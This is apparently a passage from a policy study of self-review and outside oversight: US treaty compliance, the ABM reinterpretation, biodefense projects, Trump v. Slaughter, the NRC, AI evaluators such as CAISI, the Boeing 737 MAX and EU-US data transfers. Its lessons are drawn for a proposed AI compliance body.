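The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board examines whether weapons plants are safe. Other officials decide whether the United States is keeping its treaties, and many of them work in the department that develops and buys the weapons. Their job resembles that of the office in State A that drafts the yearly certificate.

### How the United States reviews its own programs

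The Department of Defense's directive *Implementation of, and Compliance with, Arms Control Agreements* (2020) requires every branch of the department to get clearance before any research, test or exercise that "reasonably raises an issue" under a treaty. A branch that is unsure whether it needs clearance must ask. The request goes to a compliance review group for that treaty. The general counsel, the policy office and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff each supply members, and the general counsel also interprets the treaty. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, whose main business is buying and maintaining weapons, picks the group's chair and then certifies that the activity is lawful.

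Clearance in advance is the best part of this system, because changing a planned test is far easier than explaining a violation. The review group must also give its reasons and pass on any separate views from branches with a stake in the decision. But the directive doesn't require anyone to publish those reasons, and the State Department has no seat in the group. For the most secret programs, a branch first contacts the officials who oversee those programs, and one of them brings in the review group. Unless the under secretary orders a review, the process starts only when a manager notices a treaty problem in his own project.

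The public sees the result in a yearly report to Congress. The U.S. Code's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse* requires the report to assess American adherence as well as that of other countries. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2025) found that in 2024 the United States "continued to be in compliance with all of its obligations". The department's arms control bureau leads the work, but it needs the agreement of the director of national intelligence and consults the secretaries of defense and energy, whose departments run the weapons programs. If another government formally raises a legitimate concern, American officials conduct a review whose stated purpose, "to confirm" that they complied, leaves little room for finding a violation.

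The report's claims about American compliance are easier to check for some treaties than for others. On chemical weapons, officials could cite international inspectors, who verified that the United States had destroyed its declared stockpile by July 2023. On New START, a nuclear arms treaty with Russia, they admitted withholding data, notifications and inspections that the treaty required, but argued that this was a lawful countermeasure to earlier Russian violations. Readers can test that argument against the law. On biological weapons, officials stated only that all American activities were consistent with the treaty. The report gives about eight pages to the biological activities of China, North Korea, Iran and Russia, and one paragraph to those of the United States.

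Conservatives as well as arms control advocates have doubted these reports. The Heritage Foundation's *The Folly of the State Department's Assessment of U.S. Arms Control Compliance* argued that the 2012 edition replaced objective assessment with the department's policy preferences, even when judging American compliance.

### The missile defense reinterpretation of 1985

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles. In 1983 President Reagan began the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on a missile shield based partly in space. The treaty plainly covered interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. An attached statement dealt with future devices based on "other physical principles", such as lasers, and American officials later disagreed about what it allowed.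 A National Security Council paper, printed with the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting* (1987), set out the two readings.

| Type of defense | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 technology, fixed on land | Development, testing at agreed ranges and limited deployment allowed | The same |
| 1972 technology, mobile or in space | Development, testing and deployment banned | The same |
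| New technology, fixed on land | Development and testing at agreed ranges allowed; deployment only after further agreement | Development and testing anywhere allowed; deployment only after further agreement |
| New technology, mobile or in space | Development, testing and deployment banned | Development and testing allowed; deployment only after further agreement |

The last row mattered most to SDI. Officials found the broad reading while looking for room to test. In *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McFarlane (1985) told Reagan that it "came to light" as they explored the treaty for the boundaries of SDI research. According to the Council's paper, the United States had argued for the narrow reading until just before 1985, and most officials believed that the Soviet Union had resisted it, but the two governments swapped positions once SDI existed.

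Defenders of the broad reading still had a serious legal argument. Reagan's directive, *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985), held that the narrow reading reflected American hopes rather than anything the Soviet negotiators had accepted. If so, the United States would have bound itself to a limit that the Soviet Union had never agreed to. Philip Kunsberg, a Pentagon official quoted in Irish's *SDI and the ABM Treaty*, was astonished by the gap between the treaty's words and what people thought it meant.

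McFarlane announced the new, broad reading on television on October 6, 1985, five days before Reagan met his advisers to discuss it. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators in 1972, complained that it would gut the treaty, and many European allies opposed it. The Los Angeles Times' *The Reykjavik Summit* attributes the administration's partial retreat to the allies' criticism. Reagan declared the broad reading "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one, accepting that this would make the program somewhat slower, more expensive and less technically certain. He could do so because the narrow reading allowed the whole planned program of $26 billion over five years, according to an internal paper in the State Department's records.

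### A test redesigned to miss

Because Reagan kept to the narrow reading, engineers had to limit any device they tested in space so that it clearly could not do the work of an interceptor, launcher or radar. They had designed one experiment, Delta 181, to hit a missile, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger told colleagues that it was now "redesigned to miss", according to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*.

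Delta 181 is good evidence that self-review can hold back a developer, since the Pentagon gave up a result it wanted. It also illustrates how a developer adapts to a limit, because engineers can learn a good deal about how to hit a target from a near miss.

Weinberger wanted to drop the restriction. At the White House on February 3, 1987, he argued that the cost of the narrow reading had become very high. Reagan had ordered him in 1985 to report that cost every quarter, but according to the Council's paper, the president had never received a report. Officials had begun to call the broad reading the "legally correct interpretation", or LCI, while their lawyers were still deciding whether it was correct.

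Sofaer had just told the White House, in *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser of the Department of State*, that the legal work was "substantially advanced, but still incomplete". He wanted about six months to study how both countries had behaved since 1972 and to hear the Senate's views. He also warned that the broad reading might not help much. Weinberger's favored weapon was a small vehicle that would destroy missiles by ramming them. If it counted as a "missile", other articles of the treaty would still restrict its testing, so the Pentagon would need a second favorable interpretation.

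The minutes of the February 3 meeting, which are not verbatim, record the advisers' responses. Weinberger saw no need to spend six months "working up good arguments". Attorney General Edwin Meese thought the study could take three months and called for a "massive, big deal sales job". Someone had found that American officials, in the commission that handled disputes under the treaty, had made statements to the Soviets that might contradict the broad reading. Weinberger dismissed the statements as loose conversation and said the official involved should be retired.

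Reagan asked why he could not go ahead without going to Congress. His national security adviser, Frank Carlucci, replied that if they surprised Congress, it could cut SDI's funding. Kenneth Adelman, who led the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), agreed. At the meeting, the prospect of losing the budget did more to slow the president down than the legal obstacles Sofaer had raised in writing. Someone then leaked the discussion. According to talking points for the next week's meeting, the leak had made it "virtually impossible" for Reagan simply to restructure the program.

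### How the Senate held the line

Senators could challenge the administration because they had seen the record of the 1972 negotiations. The administration had at first expected them to accept the new reading of the ABM Treaty without examining that record. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and William Cohen, a Republican, spent many months extracting it from a reluctant executive branch.

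Nunn went through the record himself, compared the administration's claims with what Nixon's officials had told the Senate before it approved the treaty, and concluded that the narrow reading was right. Sofaer worked from the same documents. His study went to Congress in 1987 and, as the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty* reported, acknowledged that some of those officials had implied the narrow reading. He still thought that the text and negotiating history justified the broad one.

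The Senate Foreign Relations Committee rejected the reinterpretation in a September 1987 report, and senators voted 58 to 38 to bar funds for tests that the narrow reading did not allow, according to the Associated Press' *Report opposes treaty reinterpretation to allow for expanded 'Star Wars' testing*. The committee also warned that the dispute could affect the Senate's handling of a new treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The White House threatened a veto in its *Statement of Administration Policy*, arguing that the restriction undermined the president's authority and weakened his negotiating position.

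In November, the administration and Congress reached a one-year agreement. The administration promised not to run tests beyond what the narrow reading allowed, and Congress agreed not to write that reading into law. Congress also approved $3.9 billion for SDI instead of the $5.7 billion Reagan had requested, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Arms Funding Issues Resolved*. When the Senate approved the missile treaty in 1988, it added a condition that later presidents could not depart from the interpretation the president and Senate shared at the time.

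The broad reading remained official policy under Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, according to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*. The Clinton administration rejected it in July 1993. ACDA's acting director, Thomas Graham, told senators that the narrow reading was correct and that the treaty banned tests in space whatever technology they used, according to Malamud's *U.S. to Adhere to "Narrow" ABM Interpretation* (1993). The official reading changed because a new president wanted different things from the same treaty. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the treaty so that it could build defenses that no plausible reading allowed. Withdrawal was lawful, and it was more honest towards Russia than a strained interpretation because it came with six months' notice.

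### Secret biodefense projects

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections, so each state largely judges its own compliance. The treaty bans germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or other peaceful justification, as well as weapons designed to deliver them. A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine but not to arm a bomb, so whether its work is allowed depends partly on intent.

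On September 4, 2001, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb that it feared was for sale. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial equipment. Both projects used harmless substitutes for real weapons germs. The Pentagon also planned to make a more potent form of anthrax that Russian scientists had already created, to test whether the American vaccine worked against it.

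Government lawyers had judged such work lawful because its purpose was defensive. Defenders pointed out that the model bomb lacked a fuse and other parts it needed to work, and that nobody can prepare for an attack without understanding how an enemy would carry it out. The anthrax project had an especially clear protective use because the armed forces were giving soldiers the vaccine.

Some officials in the Clinton administration feared that the bomb project broke the treaty. The convention has no general exception for defensive weapons, and a model bomb is harder to justify as protection than a sample of anthrax. Others worried about appearances, because the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had run all three projects. Former officials told the newspaper that even the White House had not known the full scope of the work, so nobody had been in a position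 to judge the projects together, as a foreign government would have.

Two months before the article appeared, the Bush administration had rejected a draft agreement that would have added declarations and inspections to the convention. Officials told the *New York Times* that a significant reason was the need to keep such projects secret. So the government that certified its own work as defensive also rejected outside checks, partly to protect that work.

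The argument resumed over the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a laboratory that the Department of Homeland Security opened at Fort Detrick in Maryland. In 2004 an official's presentation listed the laboratory's planned tasks, which included growing, modifying, storing and dispersing germs to study threats. Three critics warned that other countries might see this as weapons development. One of them, James Leonard, had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention. The department replied that the work was purely defensive and that its scientists needed to know which threats were real.

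The department later set up an internal compliance group of senior officials and lawyers to review the laboratory's projects against the convention. This addressed the confusion of the 1990s by making someone responsible for reviewing work before it began. It did less to address the critics' main worry, because the reviewers belonged to the department that ran the laboratory, and foreign governments could not read their reasoning or visit the projects to check it.

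### Legal reviews of new weapons

Far more countries have promised to review their own weapons than are known to do so. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions on the laws of war, requires each party to determine whether international law would forbid the use of any new weapon it studies, develops or acquires. More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but researchers have generally found about 20 or fewer with a regular review procedure. Others may review weapons without announcing it, and many states buy their weapons abroad and may rely on the seller's review.

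The article sets no review procedure and does not require a state to publish its findings. In Sweden, a standing group that includes lawyers, doctors and military and technical experts reviews new weapons. In the United States, which has not joined the protocol but has reviewed weapons since 1974, lawyers in the armed services conduct most of the reviews. Most states keep the results secret because a review describes what a weapon can do. An outsider therefore can't tell how often reviewers reject a weapon or demand changes. If a country never rejects one, its designers might be careful, or its lawyers might approve weapons too readily.

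Governments rarely publish their legal reviews of weapons, so outsiders can seldom challenge the reasoning. One exception is a 1988 memorandum in which US Army lawyers concluded that it was lawful to use lasers against soldiers, even though the lasers might blind them. They reasoned that blindness was no worse than the injuries that ordinary weapons cause. Because the memorandum was public, the International Committee of the Red Cross and campaign groups could attack this reasoning directly. In 1995 countries agreed to ban lasers designed to cause permanent blindness, and the United States supported the ban. The review may have stated the law fairly in 1988, but it covered only whether the weapon was legal, and many governments thought that it should not be.

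### What made some reviews easier to believe

Written reasons helped most when an outsider could compare them with the evidence. Nunn could correct Sofaer's argument because he could read the same negotiating record. Officials gave no comparable explanation of why the CIA's model bomb was lawful, so critics had to guess their reasoning from newspaper reports. The Pentagon's review groups already write down their reasons, and a government could let selected legislators read those reasons without revealing secrets to a rival.

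Access would have mattered less without control of the budget. The Senate could refuse to fund a test, and Reagan's advisers raised this as soon as he suggested going ahead alone. Senators were willing to use this power partly because the reinterpretation threatened the Senate's authority over treaties, which gave both parties a reason to resist.

The separate arms control agency was useful even though it was weak. Its director, Adelman, supported the broad reading, but its general counsel compiled earlier official statements about the treaty and released them to the press before Sofaer had read them, which annoyed Secretary of State George Shultz. Senator Paul Simon complained in 1993 that the agency had largely been a component of the Pentagon, and he proposed giving it more power. Congress instead merged it into the State Department in 1999. The officials who now write the compliance report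 work for a department that must also manage relations with the countries it accuses and defend American policy abroad.

These checks worked best when everyone knew the facts and disagreed only about what a treaty meant. Senators knew which tests the Pentagon wanted to run in space, so they could argue about whether the treaty allowed them. The biodefense projects went years without such a debate because few people knew they existed. In State A, a legislature with access to the compliance office's reasoning might well reject the claim that an extended training run was really two runs, but it could not do so if the program's logs omitted the extension.

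## How far a US overseer can be protected from the president

The DNFSB lost its quorum slowly as its members' terms ran out, but a president can remove a quorum faster by dismissing members. For ninety years Congress could guard against this through for-cause removal protection, which let the president dismiss certain officials only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down this protection for one agency and probably ended it for most others, so Congress could no longer rely on it to protect an AI compliance body.

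### Why independent agencies depended on it

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer fraud, has five commissioners. They serve staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. These rules are meant to keep any one president from filling the commission with allies, but they achieve little if he can fire anyone who votes against him.

President Franklin Roosevelt tested the protection in 1933 by dismissing an FTC commissioner, William Humphrey, over policy. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), a unanimous Supreme Court held that Congress could protect commissioners because their work resembled that of a legislature or a court more than that of the president. Congress later gave many other agencies the same protection, including the NRC in 1974. According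 to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), Justice Neil Gorsuch and the dissenters in the 2026 case both suggested that Congress might never have given agencies such broad powers if presidents had controlled them.

### Trump v. Slaughter

In 2025 President Trump dismissed two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. His letters called their continued service inconsistent with the administration's priorities but did not accuse either of neglect or misconduct, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Slaughter sued, and the lower courts sided with her because the 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor* bound them.

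On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that Article II of the Constitution opens by giving "the executive power" to one president. Any officer who uses part of that power acts on the president's behalf, so the president must be able to dismiss the officer at will. The FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues in federal court. Roberts's opinion overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, which he called "a result in search of a rationale", according to Bomboy (2026), *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*.

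Justice Sonia Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the Constitution does not mention a presidential power to remove officials and that early American politicians disagreed about it. She thought six justices should not permanently settle such an old argument. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Chemical Safety Board among the agencies whose heads a president might now dismiss.

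The Court made an exception for the central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, it refused to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused her of mortgage fraud, which she denied. The majority held that the law entitled her to notice and a chance to respond, and that the Federal Reserve's long history set it apart from agencies like the FTC. It also wrote that "the appearance of independence" was key to the bank's design. A compliance body would need that appearance at least as much, but it would not have two centuries of American central banking history to support a similar exception.

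The Court did not define the limits of executive power. It also did not decide whether Congress can protect the judges of specialized bodies such as the Tax Court, who lack the life tenure of ordinary federal judges, or whether a president can personally dismiss "inferior officers", who work under the heads of departments. The last question could matter a good deal for AI, because an inferior officer would probably run a compliance office inside a department.

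### Which designs keep their independence

The Congressional Research Service quotes Chief Justice Roberts's statement for the majority that an agency uses executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A compliance body would mainly act against a government program, so its lawyers could argue that the ruling does not apply to it.

I would not expect that argument to get far.

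Roberts declined to give a full definition, and a national AI program would probably employ private contractors anyway. A president also has a stronger claim to control a secret national security project than an antitrust case. If the justices won't let an officer the president cannot dismiss sue a company, they seem unlikely to let such an officer halt his AI program.

| Design | Protection that survives | Power it lacks |
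|---|---|---|
| Commission that issues orders | Fixed terms, Senate confirmation and voting rules, but probably no protection from dismissal | None on paper |
| Purely advisory board | Perhaps for-cause protection, if courts agree that it uses no executive power | It cannot stop a training run or order a correction |
| Auditor answering to Congress | The president cannot dismiss its head alone | It cannot enforce the law |
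| Panel of ordinary federal judges | Life tenure | It cannot investigate or start a case |
| Private auditor under contract | Whatever the contract provides | It cannot give the government orders |

The commission has the most power but the least protection from the president. Its members could order the program to stop a training run at 10^26 operations, but the president could replace them before the order took effect, though he would have to do so publicly.

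An advisory board has a better legal position. According to DLA Piper, the majority left open the possibility that an agency using no executive power falls outside the rule. But no court has said which boards qualify, and the dissent's list is discouraging because it includes the Chemical Safety Board, which only investigates accidents and makes recommendations. The board's certificate could also cause trouble, because it is the president's job to speak for the United States to foreign governments. The board might have to publish its opinion and leave him to sign the official statement.

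The GAO is the obvious model for the third design. The comptroller general, who runs it, serves for 15 years, and only Congress can start the process of removing him. That protection limits the office's powers, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. The model's weak point is access to records. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed the GAO's lawsuit for records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, holding that the comptroller general had no standing to sue. An auditor for the AI program could likewise be refused training logs.

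Ordinary federal judges are the safest from dismissal, and Roberts named their courts as offices without executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Judges can also work with secrets, and a special court of federal judges has ruled on classified surveillance requests since 1978. That court depends heavily on what government lawyers tell it, though, and judges deciding on a training run would depend on the program in the same way. Judges also need a real dispute brought by someone with a right to sue, and it is hard to see who that would be if only people working for the program knew about a violation.

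Congress could instead create a panel of specialists inside the executive branch and give it its own investigators, but its members would be much easier to remove. The Merit Systems Protection Board works much like a court, hearing appeals from government employees who have lost their jobs. Even so, a federal appeals court held in December 2025 that the president could dismiss the board's members without cause, and the day after deciding *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to hear a former member's appeal.

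A private auditor avoids the removal question because its staff are not government officers. The government can still usually end the contract for its own convenience, paying for work already done but not for lost profits. Even if the government never threatens to do so, a firm that hopes for renewal has much the same incentive to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat had.

Congress can still make dismissing members less useful to a president. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules and supermajority votes among Congress's remaining options. If a five-member body needed four votes to issue a clean certificate and no party could hold more than three seats, at least one member from outside the president's party would have to agree. The body should need four votes even when seats are vacant. The National Law Review points out that dismissals left the FTC with two commissioners,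 both from the president's party. Under this rule, a president who emptied the AI body would get no certificate, and State B would notice. However, the minority could hold up an honest certificate for political reasons.

### The NRC since 2025

The NRC had lost much of its independence before the Court ruled, only partly through dismissal. In February 2025 Trump ordered independent agencies to submit their major rules to the White House for review. The same order barred executive branch employees from advancing, as the position of the United States, any interpretation of the law that contradicted the president's or the attorney general's. For a treaty, this restriction may matter more than the review of rules. If the attorney general decided that State A's extended training run was legally two runs, an official under such an order could not certify a violation, even if the president could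 not fire him.

In May 2025 a further order required the NRC to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months, finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026, and reconsider its assumption that even tiny doses of radiation carry some risk. The order also cut back the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the expert panel that had warned about the Detroit reactor in 1956, to the minimum the law required.

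The next month Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC under President Biden and whose term ran to 2029. Hanson said the president had acted without cause. The law still protected Hanson, since the Court did not overrule *Humphrey's Executor* for another year.

DOE has meanwhile regained part of the role that the AEC lost in 1974. Another order from May 2025 set up a program in which DOE, rather than the NRC, approves test reactors that private companies build outside DOE's laboratories. The goal was to have three running by July 4, 2026. The 1974 Act had left the government's test reactors outside the NRC's licensing, and the administration used that gap for designs that companies hope to sell. If a company later applies for a commercial license for one of these designs, the NRC is supposed to examine only new risks and not reopen those already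 dealt with by DOE, which also promotes the reactors.

The administration has a serious case for going faster. In its order on the NRC, it noted that the government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, while only two of those authorized since then have entered commercial operation. It argued that the agency guards against remote risks and ignores the cost of not building. Devanney makes a similar complaint. The administration wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050, and most reactors that other countries have started up in recent years use Russian or Chinese designs. The administration also argues that voters elect a president and not commissioners.

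Licensing explains only part of the decline. Cheap gas and weak demand for electricity stopped many projects, and the two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia ran years late mainly because of construction problems. The case for speed supports some of the changes better than others. A deadline makes a regulator decide sooner without telling it what to decide, but dismissing a commissioner or telling the NRC to accept DOE's findings also affects what it decides. Officials who wanted to win an AI race could use the same arguments about remote risks and foreign competition against a compliance body that held up a training run.

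### The AI evaluators that already exist

No federal agency has powers over AI comparable to the NRC's powers over nuclear power. The closest is CAISI, a Commerce Department unit that tests AI models under voluntary agreements with companies. It signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations of AI models, the Miami Herald reported. CAISI's director never had for-cause protection, so *Slaughter* did not make the director easier to remove.

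On June 2, Trump signed an order that put other agencies in charge of part of this work. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), calls for a classified process to measure how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency within the Pentagon, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement, and it gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role.

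The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than most civilian agencies, and there are good reasons to keep some of the results secret. But the NSA is part of the Pentagon, which would be an eager customer of a national AI program, so it would be an awkward judge of one. The 30-day window also depends on a planned release, which a government program might never have.

A week later the *Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the order took effect (summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*). Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in a letter to let CAISI publish again. He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers and alert businesses to unsafe Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd,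 *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

The pause was only partial. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on July 8 and published its findings (CAISI, 2026). On July 23 it and its British counterpart, UK AISI, released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, also a Chinese model, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models averaged 28.5. In August, however, Representative Ro Khanna complained to the commerce secretary that CAISI no longer published findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and asked why it had removed documents about its testing agreements (Khanna, 2026).

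Both of these reports were about a rival's models. If the American evaluator published only reports like these, that would be worse for a treaty than publishing nothing, because China would know it only as a critic of Chinese AI and would have little reason to believe it when it cleared an American program.

CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. Khanna wrote that the administration ousted Collin Burns in April after four days, and that many people blamed its hostility towards his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, left in July after three months. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and work under Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited Kratsios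 and Cairncross to help manage the unit. A White House official said the unit's leaders needed to be closer to decisions on AI because coordination with the Commerce Department had been poor.

By then the unit had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 8, reported that CAISSI still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Critics feared that officials might change or suppress its findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. At $500,000 a person, the rate assumed earlier for a compliance body, $10 million would pay for 20 people.

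The White House has also been secretive about the testing rules. It announced on August 3 that it had finished the voluntary framework required by the June order, but it did not release the document or say what the tests would measure, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026). *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the framework was still not public on September 10.

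Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for writing CAISI into law. A statute would make it harder for an administration to abolish or rename the unit, but after *Slaughter* it might do little to stop a president from firing its director. Congress could more safely require the unit to publish its findings by fixed dates, whichever country's models they concern. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for agencies.

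## When foreign governments relied on another country's regulator

Governments have often had to decide how far to trust another country's oversight. For decades, most accepted American safety certificates for airliners with little checking themselves. The European Union lets companies send personal data to the United States partly because American bodies oversee American surveillance. Countries also depend on their neighbors' nuclear regulators, because fallout can cross borders.

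### Aircraft certificates and the Boeing 737 MAX

The country where an airliner is designed certifies it first. Other countries then issue their own approvals but seldom repeat the work. Under an agreement in force since 2011, American and European regulators examine selected features of each other's aircraft and accept the rest. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, and Europe's regulator approved it within weeks.

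The FAA had left some of the checking to Boeing's own employees. It has long authorized manufacturers' employees to check designs on its behalf because it has never had enough specialists. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed its roughly 1,500 authorized employees, and an FAA office of about 45 people supervised the arrangement. These employees acted for the FAA when they checked designs, but they depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions.

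The MAX had new flight software, MCAS, that pushed the nose down if a sensor indicated that the aircraft was about to stall. It relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing let the software move the tail surface about four times as far as it had first told the FAA, and key FAA officials did not learn of the change. In October 2018, a false reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the design. The FAA warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way. The two crashes killed 346 people.

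China grounded its MAX fleet the next day, the same day the FAA told foreign regulators that the aircraft was still airworthy. Europe grounded it on March 12. That evening the FAA's acting head said he saw no basis for grounding it and that no other authority had supplied data to justify doing so. Canada grounded the aircraft on March 13 because satellite tracking data suggested a link between the crashes, and the United States followed a few hours later.

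| Regulator | Grounded the MAX | Cleared it | Its own work before clearing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | March 11, 2019 | December 2021 | A separate review and a test flight in China |
| Europe | March 12, 2019 | January 2021 | Approval of every design change, a wider design review and test flights by its own pilots |
| Canada | March 13, 2019 | January 2021 | A separate review, test flights and a procedure for silencing a false stall alarm |
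| United States | March 13, 2019 | November 2020 | Review of Boeing's new software, wiring and pilot training |

The FAA had a defensible reason to wait, since hardly anyone knew on March 11 why the second aircraft had crashed. China was in a trade dispute with the United States and may have been glad to act first. But Europe and Canada also stopped waiting for the FAA's opinion, and they had no such dispute.

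The FAA then invited experts from nine foreign authorities, including China's, to join FAA and NASA staff on a panel examining its work (Bellamy, 2019). The panel found that the FAA did not know enough about MCAS, and was not involved enough, to properly assess Boeing's plans for certifying it (Polek, 2019, *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*). But the panel held that the amount of delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA was adequately engaged, according to AVweb's *Review Panel*.

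A year later, a committee of the House of Representatives was harsher, finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing" (Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020)). Its chairman, Peter DeFazio, called it "mind-boggling" that Boeing and the FAA had both judged the aircraft compliant (AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). The FAA's new head, Stephen Dickson, saw room for improvement but denied that the system was broken, according to Good Morning America.

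Foreign regulators did not accept the joint review as a substitute for their own. In April 2019, Europe's aviation safety agency told the FAA that it would itself decide whether to approve each change to the MAX, delegate none of that work to the Americans, and review the flight controls more widely than Boeing proposed.

These demands show that the earlier approvals had provided little separate evidence of safety. If two regulators each pass 30 percent of unsafe designs and their mistakes are unrelated, both will pass only 9 percent. If the second mostly copies the first, the figure stays close to 30 percent, even if many more countries do the same. In 2018, dozens of national approvals might have reassured an airline passenger, but nearly all of them rested on one set of checks, many of which Boeing had done itself.

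The FAA kept some of its standing. Brazil cleared the MAX to fly again a week after the FAA did, and Europe followed only ten weeks after the FAA, building on much of the same technical work.

### European data and American surveillance

Under EU law, companies can freely send personal data to a foreign country if the European Commission, the EU's executive, finds that the country protects it about as well as the EU does. The Commission has made this finding for the United States three times. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the first in 2015 and the second in 2020, both in cases brought by Max Schrems, an Austrian activist, as Verfassungsblog's *Trump v Slaughter and Transatlantic Data Flows* (2026) recounts.

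In the 2020 case, Schrems II, the judges objected that American surveillance programs went beyond what was strictly necessary and that Europeans had no adequate way to complain. The United States had offered them an ombudsperson, a senior official in the State Department. According to datepersonale.md, the judges found no guarantee that this official was independent and no rule that let the official issue binding orders to the intelligence agencies. They upheld the standard contracts that many companies already used to transfer data, which left companies a fallback (CJEU's *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250* (2020)).

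The US Constitution made it hard for American officials to answer both objections to the ombudsperson. Ordinary federal courts would have turned most Europeans away, because plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, which is difficult when surveillance is secret. If Congress had created a special court, opponents would almost certainly have challenged limits on removing its judges. Christakis, Propp and Swire explain in *No, Trump v. Slaughter does not undo the EU-US data-transfer redress mechanism* that the Biden administration therefore used an executive order and a Justice Department regulation, both issued in October 2022.

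The result was the Data Protection Review Court, which is part of the executive branch despite its name. A European first complains to a national data protection authority, which passes the complaint to Washington. A civil liberties officer working for the director of national intelligence investigates and can order a remedy. The complainant can then appeal to three judges of the review court, who read the classified file, hear from an advocate with a security clearance and issue a decision that binds the agencies. The judges come from outside government, serve fixed terms and can be removed only for cause. The complainant learns only that the judges either found no violation or ordered a remedy, and is not told which, or whether any surveillance took place.

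Commentators disagree about how firmly the order and regulation bind a president. noyb, Schrems's campaign group, objects that Trump can change the order at any moment. Christakis and his co-authors reply that under Supreme Court precedent the executive must obey its own regulations while they are in force, and that officials can repeal this regulation only through a public, reasoned procedure. The Commission made its approval depend on the rules staying in place, so it could withdraw that approval if they were removed. But some changes may not be public, because the order lets a president add purposes for surveillance and keep the additions secret for reasons of national security.

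The EU also relied on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), a five-member American panel that can read classified files. The 2022 order encouraged the board to review whether the agencies followed the new safeguards and to certify each year whether the complaints system worked. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's three Democratic members. That left only Beth Williams, a Republican, on a board that needs three members for a quorum.

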